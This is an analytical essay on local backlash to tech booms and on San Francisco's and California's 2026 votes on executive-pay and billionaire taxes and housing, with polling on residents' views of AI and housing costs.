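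Mayor London Breed opposed San Francisco's homeless tax measure, as did Stripe, Lyft and Twitter's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, who also ran the payments company Square. Marc Benioff, who headed the software company Salesforce, supported it. The Los Angeles Times' *San Francisco voters appear on verge of adopting contentious homeless tax measure* (2018) reported that supporters had raised about $5.6 million, most of it from Benioff and Salesforce, while opponents had raised $1.4 million. CNN (2018) later put the Benioff contribution at nearly $8 million.

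Olson's prediction that a few companies will outspend a large group of residents assumes that the companies agree with each other. These companies disagreed, partly because the tax would affect them differently. Dorsey complained that Square would pay more than Salesforce, a much larger company.

Proposition C passed with about 61% of the vote, short of the two-thirds that California requires for earmarked taxes proposed by officials. The city asked a court to confirm that the tax was valid, and business groups argued that it wasn't. The city held back part of the money until 2020, when an appeals court ruled that a majority was enough for a citizens' initiative and the state's Supreme Court declined to review the case. In November 2026, California voters rejected a measure that would have stopped citizens' initiatives from passing earmarked local taxes by a simple majority, according to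 *Voters reject initiative to make it harder to raise local taxes* (Yu, 2026).

In November 2020, San Franciscans passed Proposition L by 65% to 35%. It taxed companies whose highest-paid manager earned more than 100 times the median pay of their San Francisco employees. The rates were 0.1% to 0.6% of local revenue, and supporters say the tax brought in as much as $140 million in a year.

Then the pandemic emptied San Francisco's offices, and the argument that companies could leave became more persuasive. According to a controller's office comparison cited in GlobeSt's *San Francisco Postpones Business Tax Increases to 2025* (2024), a tech company with $30 billion in sales and 10,000 local employees would pay 20 times as much business tax in San Francisco as in Mountain View, and 200 times as much as in San Jose. SPUR's *Rethinking Revenue* (2024) suggests that high costs, a complicated system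 and uncertainty about further increases may have led some companies to leave.

Proposition M of 2024 reorganised the city's business taxes and cut the executive pay rates by about 80%, to between 0.02% and 0.129%. It passed with 69% of the vote, slightly more than the executive tax had received four years earlier.

Voters may have passed the measure without changing their minds about executive pay. It also exempted most businesses with revenue of up to $5 million and, according to Morgan Lewis' *San Francisco Passes Prop M Changes for Business Taxes* (2024), would increase taxes for larger businesses overall. A voter could have supported it for either reason alone. An attempt to raise the executive tax failed in June 2026.

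The homelessness tax survived the 2024 changes better, although its rates changed too. One likely reason is that its revenue pays for specific services, whose providers and clients would notice a cut. The executive pay tax went into the city's general budget, so no particular group lost its funding when the rates fell.

### When the city acted on a technology

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first major American city to ban its departments, including the police, from using facial recognition. Supervisors approved the ban 8 to 1. Civil liberties groups had campaigned for it because they were concerned about surveillance and about software that misidentified women and people with darker skin more often. Housing played no obvious part, and tenant groups weren't leading the campaign.

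San Francisco's ban on facial recognition covered only the city's own use of the technology. Private companies could still develop it there, sell it to other police forces and use it in shops. The city's police could also get around the ban. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that they had asked other agencies to run facial recognition searches for them at least five times. None of the searches produced a match.

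Other cities, including Oakland and Boston, copied San Francisco's ban on city use of facial recognition. Later in 2019, California prohibited police from using facial recognition with body cameras for three years, under a bill by Phil Ting, who represented San Francisco in the state legislature. That law expired at the start of 2023. It shows that local concern about a technology can reach state law, and its passage did not depend on anger about rents or a public vote.

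A city has little control over a technology when it isn't the customer, as the robotaxi dispute showed. California's Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, and the state's Public Utilities Commission licenses paid rides. In August 2023 the commission voted 3 to 1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour. The city's fire and transport officials had objected, citing dozens of cases in which the cars got in the way of emergency crews. Protesters had spent the summer disabling robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their hoods.

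In October a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which then dragged her about 20 feet. The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits, citing safety and the company's misrepresentation of the incident. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide, and its owner, General Motors, gave up on robotaxis in December 2024. The state changed how the company deployed its AI only after an injury and a dispute over disclosure, even though people had protested and the city had objected for months.

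In November 2024, San Franciscans voted on a third Proposition L, which would have taxed robotaxi and ride-hailing companies 1% to 4.5% of their local revenue to fund public transport. It got nearly 57% of the vote but never took effect. Proposition M, the business tax measure on the same ballot, had a clause that could cancel L if M got more votes, which it did, according to Ballotpedia's *San Francisco, California, Proposition L*.

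The robotaxi opponents were mostly concerned about safety, traffic and control of the streets, though some also resented tech companies in general. Even a majority of the city's voters can be outvoted by the rest of the state. In 2020, 60% of San Franciscans voted against the measure that let Uber and Lyft keep treating drivers as contractors, according to Redmond's *Big money didn’t win in San Francisco*, but it passed statewide.

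### Seattle, Queens and Berlin

Seattle has twice faced threats that companies would leave, with opposite results. In the first case, in May 2018, the city council unanimously approved a "head tax" on large companies of $275 a year per employee to pay for housing and homeless services. Amazon, the city's largest private employer, had paused planning for a new tower during the debate. Businesses then funded a petition to put a repeal on the ballot, and the council repealed the tax, 7 to 2, four weeks after passing it.

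Amazon later put about $1.5 million into the 2019 council elections through a business group's campaign fund, and most of the candidates it backed lost. In July 2020 the council passed a new tax of 0.7% to 2.4% on salaries above $150,000 at large employers, again by a vote of 7 to 2. The tax raised more than $200 million in its first year, over four times what the head tax would have raised, and survived a lawsuit from the local chamber of commerce.

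Unlike the earlier one, the new tax exempted lower-paid jobs, so opponents couldn't easily call it a tax on supermarket workers. The pandemic had left the city short of money while Amazon's sales soared, and council members had learned from the 2019 election that they could oppose Amazon and keep their seats. But Amazon has since acted on its threat by placing much of its growth in neighbouring Bellevue, which doesn't have the tax.

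Mountain View, Google's home city, approved a smaller tax around the time of Seattle's first one, though it gets far less attention. In November 2018, about 70% of voters backed a tax per employee that would cost Google a little over $3 million a year. Google didn't fight it. The amount was tiny for the company, and moving its headquarters would have been very expensive.

Threatening to leave gives a company no leverage over people who want it gone, such as the opponents of Amazon's planned headquarters in Queens, New York. Amazon had promised 25,000 jobs in return for about $3 billion in state and city subsidies. Local politicians and unions objected to the subsidies and to Amazon's hostility to unions, and residents feared higher rents. Polls found that most New York voters supported the plan. But one opponent, State Senator Michael Gianaris, was in line for a seat on a board that could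 have blocked the plan, and Amazon withdrew in February 2019.

In Berlin, activists spent nearly two years opposing Google's plan for a start-up campus in a former electricity substation in Kreuzberg, a district where rents were rising quickly. They also objected to Google's data collection. In October 2018 Google gave the building to two social organisations and said the protests weren't the reason. It kept its other Berlin offices. Amazon also kept expanding in New York after cancelling its planned headquarters there. Within a year it had leased space in Manhattan for 1,500 employees, without the subsidies it had been offered for the headquarters.

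### What the successful campaigns had in common

Backlash against earlier tech booms led to lasting changes where local governments already had the power to act. San Francisco could limit office construction, tax business revenue and control what its police bought. It couldn't ban commuter buses or license robotaxis, and its attempts to influence them achieved much less. This suggests that anger over AI wealth is unlikely to change AI models, because cities have no similar power over how companies train or test them.

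Most winners also had an organisation that could survive an election loss or pay for a campaign. San Francisco's growth-control group kept going for seven years before it won. The Coalition on Homelessness had existed for decades before it gained a billionaire's support. Olson would expect organised groups like these to win, but not necessarily that a billionaire would take the Coalition's side. The bus protests came closer to Hirschman's idea that people find protest worthwhile in itself. A few dozen people with a banner got the city's attention, but their concrete gains were modest.

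Going directly to voters helped, since supervisors abandoned the 2016 and 2019 tech taxes before the public could vote. But it wasn't essential, as supervisors put the successful executive pay tax on the ballot themselves, and Seattle's council passed its payroll tax without a public vote. Companies also had less influence when they disagreed with each other or when leaving would have cost them more than the tax.

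Residents did not change a technology, or even ask to, in any of the cases driven mainly by housing. Facial recognition and robotaxis raised concerns separate from housing, and mostly different people campaigned about them. These cases are weak support for the idea that San Francisco tenants will end up regulating AI. However, the AI industry's own employees warn about its dangers, which could bring housing and technology campaigners together in a way that Twitter and Google buses never did.

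### Why famous cases mislead

People remember disputes that were dramatic or that somebody won, which can make local opposition look more successful than it was. San Francisco's growth-control movement won the 1986 office cap, but that was its only win in six major attempts between 1971 and 2000. Most company arrivals never lead to a dispute. Few of the 391 that Qian and Tan studied made national news because of a protest.

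The bias can also hide successes. A developer may agree to a housing fee because a ballot measure looks likely, as happened in 1981, and historians may never hear about it because there is no election result to study. Companies' successes can be hidden in the same way, because officials may drop an idea for a tax after one phone call from a company.

A fairer test would compare every similar proposal in cities with and without a tech boom, but even one comparison can be useful. Portland, Oregon, adopted a tax on companies with large gaps between executive and worker pay in 2016, four years before San Francisco did and with a much lower concentration of tech wealth. San Francisco might have passed its tax even if Twitter and Uber had been based elsewhere.

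## How San Francisco and California voted on wealth and housing in 2026

In June 2026, San Franciscans rejected a higher tax on large companies with highly paid executives. In November, most of them supported a tax on billionaires' wealth, but California as a whole rejected it. None of the measures in the table would have regulated AI.

| Measure | What it would do | Result | Money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
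| Proposition D, city, June | Raise the tax on companies with highly paid executives | Failed, 46% to 54% | $5.8 million spent against, $2.7 million for |
| Proposition C, city, June | Exempt more businesses from tax, and block D if C got more votes | Failed, 34% to 66% | $6.6 million raised for |
| Proposition 40, state, November | Tax billionaires' wealth once, at 5% | Failed, about 47% to 53% | $152 million raised against |
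| Proposition I, city, November | Put city money into "social housing" | Failed | More than $2.7 million raised against |
| Proposition C, city, November | Set aside more city money for affordable housing | Passed, with 80% in early returns | – |

### The executive pay tax

Proposition D of June 2026 would have raised San Francisco's executive pay tax, which applies when a company's top manager earns more than 100 times the median pay of its employees in the city. The new rates, 0.183% to 1.121% of a company's San Francisco revenue, would have been more than nine times the current rates and nearly double the rates before voters cut them in 2024. The measure would also have compared the manager's pay with the median for all the company's employees, wherever they worked. San Francisco wages are high, so this would have raised the ratio at most companies and made more of them owe the tax.

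The city expected $250 million to $300 million a year from the change. Labour unions put D on the ballot to help close a budget gap of more than $600 million, which had already led Mayor Daniel Lurie to cut programmes and lay off staff. Their campaign was mostly about public hospitals and city services, which were also losing federal money. Eight of the eleven supervisors supported the measure.

Lurie and the Chamber of Commerce argued that Proposition D would drive employers away or stop them from coming. The Chamber also put a rival measure, Proposition C, on the same ballot. Most businesses with revenue below $5 million owe no gross receipts tax, and C would have raised that limit to $7.5 million, costing the city $30 million to $40 million a year. If both measures passed, only the one with more votes would take effect.

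About 800 businesses would have gained from C, but its sponsors' "top priority was to ensure that Proposition D didn't move forward," the Chamber's policy director told Kurnick (2026) in *San Franciscans voted on opposing tax measures*. The tech industry's local trade group, sf.citi (2026), supported C and opposed D. Lurie opposed both and said ballot showdowns were counterproductive.

By 10 June, officials had counted 95,973 votes for D and 111,038 against, according to Local News Matters' *San Francisco County* (2026). C had 68,877 votes in favour, or 34%. About 48,500 ballots remained, and D needed roughly two-thirds of them to pass. The San Francisco Department of Elections (2026) certified the election on 25 June, with turnout of nearly 51%, and the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Declaration of Election Results* (2026) made both defeats official.

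Opponents of D spent $5.8 million and supporters spent $2.7 million (Mission Local, 2026). Some of the opponents' money went to the campaign for C, so the $5.8 million overlaps with the $6.6 million that Kurnick gives for C. Google co-founder Sergey Brin gave $500,000 to a committee against D, according to Fox Business' *San Francisco voters reject tax hike targeting companies with highly paid executives*.

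### What a tech company would have paid

Three weeks before the vote, the city's economists worked through some hypothetical tax bills in the San Francisco Controller's Office's *Raising the Overpaid Executive Gross Receipts Tax / Reducing Business Taxes* (2026). The first step is to decide how much of a company's revenue counts as San Francisco revenue. Since 2024 the formula for most businesses has been:

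**San Francisco revenue = 25% × (share of payroll in the city × total revenue) + 75% × sales in the city**

Suppose a tech company headquartered in San Francisco has $30 billion in revenue, 40% of its payroll in the city and $30 million in local sales. The payroll part comes to 0.25 × 0.40 × $30 billion, or $3 billion. The sales part is 0.75 × $30 million, or $22.5 million. The city would therefore tax the company on about $3.02 billion.

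If the company's top manager earned 350 times as much as the median San Francisco employee, the current rate would be 0.06% and the annual tax $1.8 million. The Controller's Office estimated that D's new definition would raise the ratio to 583. The new rate at that ratio was 0.93%, which would make the tax $28.1 million. If the company moved all its payroll out of the city, it would owe only the sales part of the tax, about $209,000.

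The economists did the same sums for two companies based elsewhere.

| Hypothetical company | Current tax | Tax under D | Saving from moving all payroll out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tech headquarters: $30 billion revenue, 40% of payroll in the city | $1.8 million | $28.1 million | $27.9 million |
| Tech branch: $10 billion revenue, 5% of payroll | $106,000 | $1.5 million | $1.4 million |
| National retailer: $90 billion revenue, 1% of payroll | $195,000 | $3.6 million | $1.7 million |

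The $28.1 million figure is probably too high, because the Controller's Office seems to have misapplied a percentage. It reported that San Francisco wages are about 40% higher than the US average. If median pay is $140,000 in San Francisco and $100,000 across the company, using the company-wide median raises the pay ratio by 40%. The office's economists instead treated the company-wide median as 40% lower than San Francisco's, which raises the ratio by 67%. With a 40% increase, the headquarters company's ratio would be 490, its rate 0.748% and its tax $22.6 million. The retailer's tax would fall to $2.7 million, and the tech branch's wouldn't change.

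Even $22.6 million may be too high an estimate for a company with so many of its staff in San Francisco, since their pay would keep the company-wide median high. If the ratio stayed at 350, the tax would be $16.8 million. A company with many low-paid workers abroad could owe more. Under any of these assumptions, the tax would be at least nine times what the company pays now.

It is unclear whether that would make a company leave. If the headquarters company employed 4,000 people in San Francisco (an invented figure), leaving would save it about $7,000 per employee a year, which is small compared with a tech salary or the cost of losing engineers who don't want to move. But the city's other business taxes also depend partly on payroll, so the full saving would be larger. The retailer would have less to gain from leaving, because more than half of its tax comes from sales to San Franciscans.

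D would also have been an odd way to tax AI wealth. The tax would have depended on the gap between the pay of a company's top manager and its median employee, and the median employee at a frontier lab may be very well paid. A lab with median pay of $500,000 would have owed nothing unless its top manager made more than $50 million, while a supermarket chain with median pay of $35,000 would have owed the tax once its top manager made $3.5 million. The Controller's Office expected retailers to pay 27% of the tax, although they accounted for only 5% of the city's broader business tax base. The information industry, which includes most tech companies, would have paid 36%.

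### Whether companies were already leaving

The Controller's Office also measured how much of their payroll companies kept in San Francisco. Among information companies that filed city taxes in 2018, 2021, 2024 and 2025, the average share was 44% in 2018, 19% in 2021 and 11% in both 2024 and 2025. The average fell from 44% to 27% at financial companies and from 31% to 22% at retailers.

These numbers helped the case against D, but they don't show that taxes drove companies out. Most of the fall at information companies came by 2021, when the pandemic had emptied the city's offices, and the Controller's Office lists remote work and a shrinking population as likely causes alongside higher taxes. A company's San Francisco share also falls if it hires in Texas without cutting any jobs in San Francisco. The sample includes only companies that filed in 2018, so it leaves out Anthropic, founded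 in 2021, and every other newer AI company. AI companies could have been moving into the city while older tech companies spread to other places.

The economists then used a model of the city's economy to forecast the effect of D. They added $275 million a year to the costs of the industries that would pay, and $275 million to city spending. Over 20 years, San Francisco would have on average 944 fewer jobs than without the tax, or roughly one job in 800, because private companies would cut more jobs than the city would add. The city's output would be $206 million a year lower. For C, the economists used the same model and forecast a gain of 90 jobs.

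The model uses average responses for each industry. The Controller's Office warned that the losses could be larger, since D would fall on a few big companies that were already reducing their presence in the city. They could also be smaller, if AI companies gain so much from being near each other that they respond less to a tax than the average company. The economists concluded that San Francisco was not in a downward spiral, but that taxing a shrinking base raised the risk of one. They advised waiting.

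Voters could reasonably have seen that forecast as a reason to support the tax or to oppose it. The predicted loss of 944 jobs was modest for a tax that would have filled nearly half of the budget gap. But the city's own economists were predicting harm, and Lurie was making much the same argument.

### The billionaire tax

Proposition 40, a statewide measure from the health care union SEIU-United Healthcare Workers West, would have imposed a 5% tax on the net worth of anyone who was worth at least $1 billion and lived in California on 1 January 2026. The union proposed spending 90% of the money on health care, to make up for federal cuts. The tax would have excluded real estate and some retirement savings, according to Inquisitr's *California voters reject Prop 40's 5% billionaire tax, AP projects* (2026), so it would have fallen mainly on shares and other financial wealth.

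The tax would have applied to the richest people in AI but to almost none of their employees. A founder worth $20 billion, about what each of Anthropic's seven founders holds at the IPO price, would have owed $1 billion. An engineer with $40 million in shares would have owed nothing, although such engineers are among those bidding for houses in San Francisco. The money would have gone to hospitals and clinics across the state, with none set aside for housing.

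Critics also attacked the details of the tax. GrowSF's *Proposition 40* (2026), a voter guide from a San Francisco group that opposed the measure, points out that the tax would apply to a billionaire's entire fortune, phasing in between $1 billion and $1.1 billion. Someone with $1 billion would owe nothing and someone with $1.1 billion would owe $55 million, more than half of the extra $100 million. A married couple would count as one person. Every Californian filing a 2026 state tax return would also have to declare that they weren't a billionaire or fill in the wealth tax forms.

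Democrats split over the billionaire tax. Governor Gavin Newsom opposed it, warning that rich residents might leave. San Francisco's Democratic Party also rejected it by a lopsided vote. *San Francisco Democrats break with their party over the billionaire tax* (Hong, 2026) describes that vote as a break with the state party. Nancy Pelosi, the city's longtime member of Congress, declined to endorse the tax. Labour groups were also divided.

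The tax's residency date complicated the warning about departures. Any billionaire who lived in California on 1 January would have owed the tax, so leaving after the November vote would have saved nothing. Those who had left before January were already gone, whatever voters decided. The remaining danger was that billionaires, or founders who expected to become billionaires, would leave because they feared a second "one-time" tax. That fear had some basis, since the union plans to try again in 2028, according to LAist's *California voters reject Prop 40 billionaire tax* (2026).

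*Prop. 40, California's 'billionaire tax' fails at the ballot box* (Bradley, 2026) reports that opponents, including prominent tech leaders, raised about $152 million and were spending $1 million a day in the last weeks. CBS News (2026) reported that the campaign broke the state's spending record for a tax measure. Opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one according to LAist, but by nearly five to one according to KQED. The reporters may have counted different committees, since billionaires were also paying for two rival measures, Propositions 41 and 42, each written to cancel the wealth tax if it got more votes than Proposition 40.

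The Associated Press called the defeat of Proposition 40, the 5% billionaire tax, on 9 November, when 53.8% of the votes counted were against it. By the next day the count was 52.9% against and 47.1% for, according to Focal News' *California Voters Reject Landmark 5% Billionaire Tax as Prop. 40 Fails* (2026). The state has until 11 December to certify the final totals.

### Two housing measures in November

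San Franciscans also voted on two plans to put more city money into affordable housing. November's Proposition C, unrelated to June's Proposition C, raises the yearly amount from about $50 million to as much as $125 million. It had wide support and was at 80% in early returns, according to Gilman (2026), *One San Francisco affordable-housing measure set to pass, but other in doubt*.

San Francisco's progressives put forward Proposition I, which they said would pay for European-style social housing. Real-estate interests had raised more than $2.7 million to defeat it and were outspending its supporters four to one, according to *Real-estate money floods fight against San Francisco ‘social housing’ measure* (Jiménez, 2026). The measure was losing badly on election night.

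The 80% vote for C shows that San Franciscans were willing to spend a lot more on housing, but those voters could have blamed AI money, the city's building rules or nobody in particular for the shortage.

### San Francisco against the rest of California

San Francisco and California voted differently on Proposition 40. In the city, 52.83% of the 198,536 votes counted by 4 November were for the tax, according to KQED's *SF Has More Billionaires Than Any City in California* (2026). The city has more than 530,000 registered voters, so that share may have changed slightly as counting continued, but Focal News also reported that the city had backed the tax.

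A majority for a billionaire tax in San Francisco, the main AI hub, is weak evidence of a backlash against the industry, because the city also supported taxing the rich in 2022. That year's Proposition 30 would have taxed California's richest residents to pay for electric vehicles. In early returns, 63.3% of San Francisco voters supported it, while 59.1% of voters statewide opposed it, according to Axios' *How San Francisco voted on Prop. 30* (2022).

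| Measure | Yes in San Francisco | Yes in California | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proposition 30, 2022 | 63.3% | 40.9% | 22 points |
| Proposition 40, 2026 | 52.8% | 47.1% | 6 points |

Between the two votes, an AI boom made some San Francisco residents extraordinarily rich and sent rents up. Support fell 10 points in the city while rising 6 points statewide, which shrank the city's lead over the state by about three-quarters. If the boom had turned the city against the rich, that lead should have grown.

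The comparison is rough. All four percentages come from incomplete counts, and in 2022 San Francisco still had about 104,000 ballots to process. Proposition 30 was a tax on income, while Proposition 40 was a tax on wealth, which was newer and easier to attack. The campaign for Proposition 30 was also well funded, mostly by Lyft, and some San Franciscans may have voted for it because they supported electric cars, without caring much who paid. But these differences seem unlikely to explain the whole 16-point gap between the two results, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the AI boom had made San Franciscans keener to tax the rich.

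Votes in the wider Bay Area don't fit a simple theory of backlash either. San Mateo and Santa Clara counties, home to Google, Meta and Nvidia, appeared to vote against the tax, according to a KQED article reprinted in full by La Vie Zine. Coastal counties from Los Angeles to Humboldt mostly supported it, including some with hardly any tech industry. Homeownership is more common in San Mateo and Santa Clara than in San Francisco, and homeowners there have gained from rising prices. The result is therefore consistent with renters driving a backlash, but also with people voting to protect companies that employ them or their neighbours.

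Within San Francisco, support varied by neighbourhood. KQED's precinct map shows 50% to 70% support in the Mission, Bayview-Hunters Point, the Tenderloin, SoMa, Hayes Valley and Parkside. The no votes were mainly in the Marina, Cow Hollow, Pacific Heights, Seacliff and Twin Peaks, which include some of the city's richest areas.

Income probably explains more of that map than renting does. The Marina, which is full of renters, many of them well paid, voted no, while Parkside, a west-side neighbourhood made up mostly of owner-occupied houses, voted yes. No published analysis seems to have matched the precinct results with rents, incomes or housing tenure, and even a good match wouldn't show how individual renters voted. Comparing the 2026 map with the one for 2022 would be a more useful test. The Mission voted overwhelmingly against dot-com offices in 2000, so its support for taxing billionaires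 may be weak evidence of a reaction to AI. If support held up best since 2022 where rents rose most, that would be better evidence that the boom mattered.

### Why the taxes lost

In all three losing campaigns for taxes or social housing, opponents had at least twice as much money as supporters. Olson's theory predicts that imbalance, and Propositions D and 40 lost by margins small enough that the money could have changed the results. In the June count, fewer than 4% of the people who voted on D would have had to switch sides for it to pass.

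But heavy spending often fails in San Francisco. Opponents of the 1986 office cap outspent its supporters four to one and lost. In 2020 voters passed all three of the city's major tax measures, including the original executive pay tax and a tax on large property sales that big donors had attacked, as Redmond wrote at the time. In June 2026 the Chamber's own measure got barely a third of the vote with $6.6 million behind it, though the Chamber cared more about beating D. Wealthy opponents also spend most against measures they think might pass, so heavy spending is partly a sign that a tax was already popular. San Franciscans saw the same statewide campaign against Proposition 40 as other Californians, yet most of the city's votes in the early count supported the tax.

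Fear of losing employers explains the difference between the city's two tax votes better than money does. About 46% of San Franciscans voted for a city tax on large companies in June, and about 53% voted for a state tax on billionaires in November. If a company leaves San Francisco over a city tax, the city loses the jobs and revenue, whereas the loss from a billionaire leaving California over a state tax is spread across the whole state. Peterson's theory would predict this caution about local taxes, but he expected it from officials, and eight of the city's eleven supervisors supported the June tax. The Frisc (2026) concluded that enough voters had accepted Lurie's argument that the tax would do long-term damage to a recovering economy.

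However, different people voted in the two elections. June turnout was only 51%, and the only supervisor contests were in District 2, which includes the Marina and Pacific Heights, and District 4. Supporters of D described both districts as more conservative than the rest of the city. Turnout is usually higher in November, which could explain some of the 7-point difference.

Lurie's popularity is consistent with every result in the city's own elections. He opposed both tax measures in June, and both failed. In November, KQED's *Lurie-Backed Propositions Appear Headed to Victory in San Francisco* (2026) reported that his side was winning again. Eskenazi (2026), in *We are all in San Francisco’s ‘March for Billionaires’ now*, a column critical of the mayor's rich backers, concedes that voters gave him everything he asked for. Lurie could have built this record by persuading voters or by picking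 the side that was going to win. June's Proposition C is a small piece of evidence that he wasn't simply leading a pro-business electorate, since voters firmly rejected a business tax cut that he also opposed. His popularity can't explain why the rest of California voted down Proposition 40.

A general dislike of taxes can explain more of the statewide picture. Americans for Tax Reform, which campaigns against taxes, lists several other local measures that failed in June. San Diego voters rejected a tax on second homes by 54% to 46%, the same rounded margin by which San Francisco rejected D's tax on large companies. Los Angeles rejected a higher hotel tax by 53% to 47%. By that comparison, San Francisco voted much like other cities. But a list of defeats leaves out the taxes that passed. On the same day, about 80% of San Francisco voters approved a $535 million bond for earthquake and fire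 safety, which adds an estimated $74.50 a year to the property tax on a home assessed at $1 million.

In November, Californians rejected the billionaire tax, Proposition 40, but approved a tax on high incomes, according to LAist's *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures* (2026). The defeat of Proposition 40 is therefore hard to read as sympathy for the rich. Walters (2026), in *California's election featured a big showdown over taxes*, places it in a long record of Californians using the ballot to reject or limit taxes, but the high-income tax doesn't fit that record. Proposition 40 fell a few points short, probably because of something specific to it, such as its novelty, its drafting or the $152 million campaign against it.

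The results are weak evidence about anger at AI companies because no measure was about them. The unions behind D campaigned on the city's deficit, and the union behind Proposition 40 campaigned on federal health care cuts. A San Franciscan who was furious with OpenAI might have voted against D to protect a job at a bank, and one who had never thought about AI might have voted for Proposition 40 to keep a hospital open. Unions and tenant groups look for whatever will win votes, and during the boom they chose to campaign against overpaid executives and billionaires in general. That is some evidence that they expected a campaign against AI companies to win fewer votes. On housing, the issue most closely tied to the boom, the well-funded opponents were real-estate companies.

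## What surveys and protests show about residents' views of AI

Pollsters can ask San Franciscans directly whether they blame AI companies for high rents, which the 2026 votes can't show. But the most detailed regional poll on the subject is from 2024 and covers the tech industry as a whole.

### Who residents blame for housing costs

In August 2024, the think tank Joint Venture Silicon Valley and the Bay Area News Group polled more than 1,650 registered voters by phone in San Francisco and four nearby counties. According to The Star's *US poll* (2024), 80% blamed the tech industry for driving up housing and living costs. Three-quarters worried about the growing income gap between tech workers and everyone else, and only 41% said their finances improved when Silicon Valley was doing well.

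The 80% figure probably overstates how many people are angry at the industry, partly because people readily agree with an explanation a pollster offers. They can also think tech money raises rents without believing the companies did anything wrong. One respondent, a San Francisco marketing manager, said the region had created "a zero-sum fight" by not building enough homes.

GrowSF's *Tracking SF's issues* (2025) reports a July 2025 poll that asked San Franciscans how serious a problem each item on a list was. Of those polled, 80% called the cost of housing and rent an extremely or very serious problem, and 35% said the same of the tech industry's influence on city government, a smaller share than for violent crime. GrowSF campaigns for more housing and its founders come from the tech industry, and the industry's political influence is a different complaint from high rents. Unlike the 2024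 poll, though, this one shows how the industry ranks against the city's other problems.

By the following summer, housing costs topped the list, according to GrowSF's *July 2026 Poll Results* (2026). In the same poll, 43% called too little growth and development a serious problem, while only 10% said that of too much. If residents blamed the AI boom for their high rents, more of them might have complained about too much growth.

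Polls about housing construction give less consistent results. In GrowSF's *How popular is housing* (2025), 62% wanted the city to guarantee permits for projects that follow its rules. 48 Hills' *Poll shows SF voters don’t believe market-rate housing will help crisis* (2021) reports that 56% thought the city had already allowed enough market-rate housing, while 37% disagreed. Opinion may have changed between the two polls, but the questions also differed. A tenant could want faster approvals and still want most new apartments to be subsidised.

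The San Francisco Chamber of Commerce, the city's business lobby, polled 500 residents (Nova, 2026, *San Francisco poll shows city life is improving*). Its *CityBeat 2026 Poll Results* (2026) describes continuing high concern about housing costs alongside significant support for attracting and keeping businesses. The Chamber had an interest in finding support for businesses because it was about to fight a business tax, but voters rejected the tax four months later.

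Residents don't seem to hold the mayor responsible either, or at least not enough to turn against him. In a San Francisco Chronicle poll of 961 people in July 2025, Daniel Lurie scored low on the cost of housing, yet three-quarters approved of his work overall, according to ABC7's *Are San Franciscans satisfied with how Mayor Lurie is performing?*

San Francisco voters had similarly mixed feelings during an earlier tech boom. University of San Francisco researchers found that most thought the industry was good for the city. But many didn't see it benefiting their own families, and housing was their main worry, according to KQED's *San Francisco voters conflicted about tech boom*.

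No poll from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked San Franciscans whether they blame AI companies in particular for their rents. The second link between AI wealth and AI rules, that residents blame AI companies for the harm they suffer, therefore remains mostly untested.

### Whether neighbours of the industry think differently about AI

Bay Area residents appear more hopeful about AI than other Californians. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Bay Area Stands Alone on AI* (2025) draws on a YouGov survey of 1,601 California adults conducted in June and July 2025. Bay Area residents were more likely to call AI "very important" to the state's economic growth and less likely to expect it to reduce the number of jobs. The Carnegie Endowment links this to their greater use of AI at work.

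Other reasons are possible. Some Bay Area residents work for AI companies or sell to people who do. Others moved there because they liked technology, and some of the people hurt most by high rents have left, as Hirschman's theory would predict. The survey can't separate these explanations. About a fifth of Californians live in the Bay Area, so if YouGov sampled each region in proportion to its population, only about 310 respondents came from there, and the margin of error for that group is nearly 6 percentage points.

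Residents can be hopeful about AI's economic effects and still distrust tech companies. *Joint Venture survey shows optimism has ‘fizzled’ in Silicon Valley* (Bensen, 2026) reports on a poll of 1,801 Bay Area residents, in which 53% said hard work alone wasn't enough to get ahead and build a good life there. Distrust of tech companies had also risen.

But distrust has risen across the country too. In 2019, more American voters were concerned about the government than about tech companies, by 58% to 35%. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* describes a 28-point shift since then, which leaves concern about tech companies 5 points ahead. Rising distrust in the Bay Area may therefore have little to do with the fortunes people are making there.

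Joint Venture's chief executive, Russell Hancock, thinks local inequality is a cause. In The Almanac's *Distrust of tech helps drive populist fervor in Silicon Valley* (2026), he says the region scores 83 on the Gini index, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 100, when one person has everything. He says that score creates "the conditions for the French Revolution." South Africa, among the most unequal countries, scores 63.

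Comparing Silicon Valley's Gini score of 83 with South Africa's 63 is misleading because the first appears to measure wealth and the second measures income. Wealth is much more unequal than income almost everywhere, and estimates of the wealth Gini for the whole United States are also in the 80s. Silicon Valley is very unequal, but its score alone is no reason to expect a revolt there sooner than in Ohio.

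### Products, companies, wealth and rules

A San Franciscan might use an AI model every day, distrust the company that makes it, resent its employees' wealth and have no opinion about safety testing. Sektnan (2026), in *Californians are using AI at work but still doubt its payoff*, found this kind of split in April 2026. Most working Californians surveyed used AI on the job, but most Californians weren't persuaded that it would strengthen the state's economy or improve conditions for workers.

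The table separates these subjects, using the 2024 Bay Area poll and two statewide polls. The Dallas Express' *California poll* reports on an Emerson College survey. The MacArthur Foundation's *People in California Want Strong Laws Governing AI* summarises a survey for TechEquity, which campaigns for more accountability from the tech industry. The questions are paraphrased, and an asterisk marks a margin of error calculated only from the sample size. The true margin is usually somewhat larger.

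| Subject and question | Place and date | Sample | Margin of error | Result | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Products: how will AI affect jobs in your industry? | California, February 2026 | 1,000 likely voters | 3 points | 63% fewer, 8% more, 29% no change | The Dallas Express |
| Companies: do leading tech companies have too much power? | Five Bay Area counties, August 2024 | 1,650 registered voters | 2.4 points* | 75% yes | The Star |
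| Wealth: are you concerned that AI will benefit only wealthy corporations? | California, 2025 | 1,400 residents | 2.6 points* | 59% yes | MacArthur Foundation |
| Rules: do you want strong laws to make AI fair? | California, 2025 | 1,400 residents | 2.6 points* | 70% yes | MacArthur Foundation |

The wealth question comes closest to addressing local fortunes, but it is about corporations, not AI engineers who outbid other residents for housing. A Californian could answer yes while living hundreds of miles from anyone who got rich from AI.

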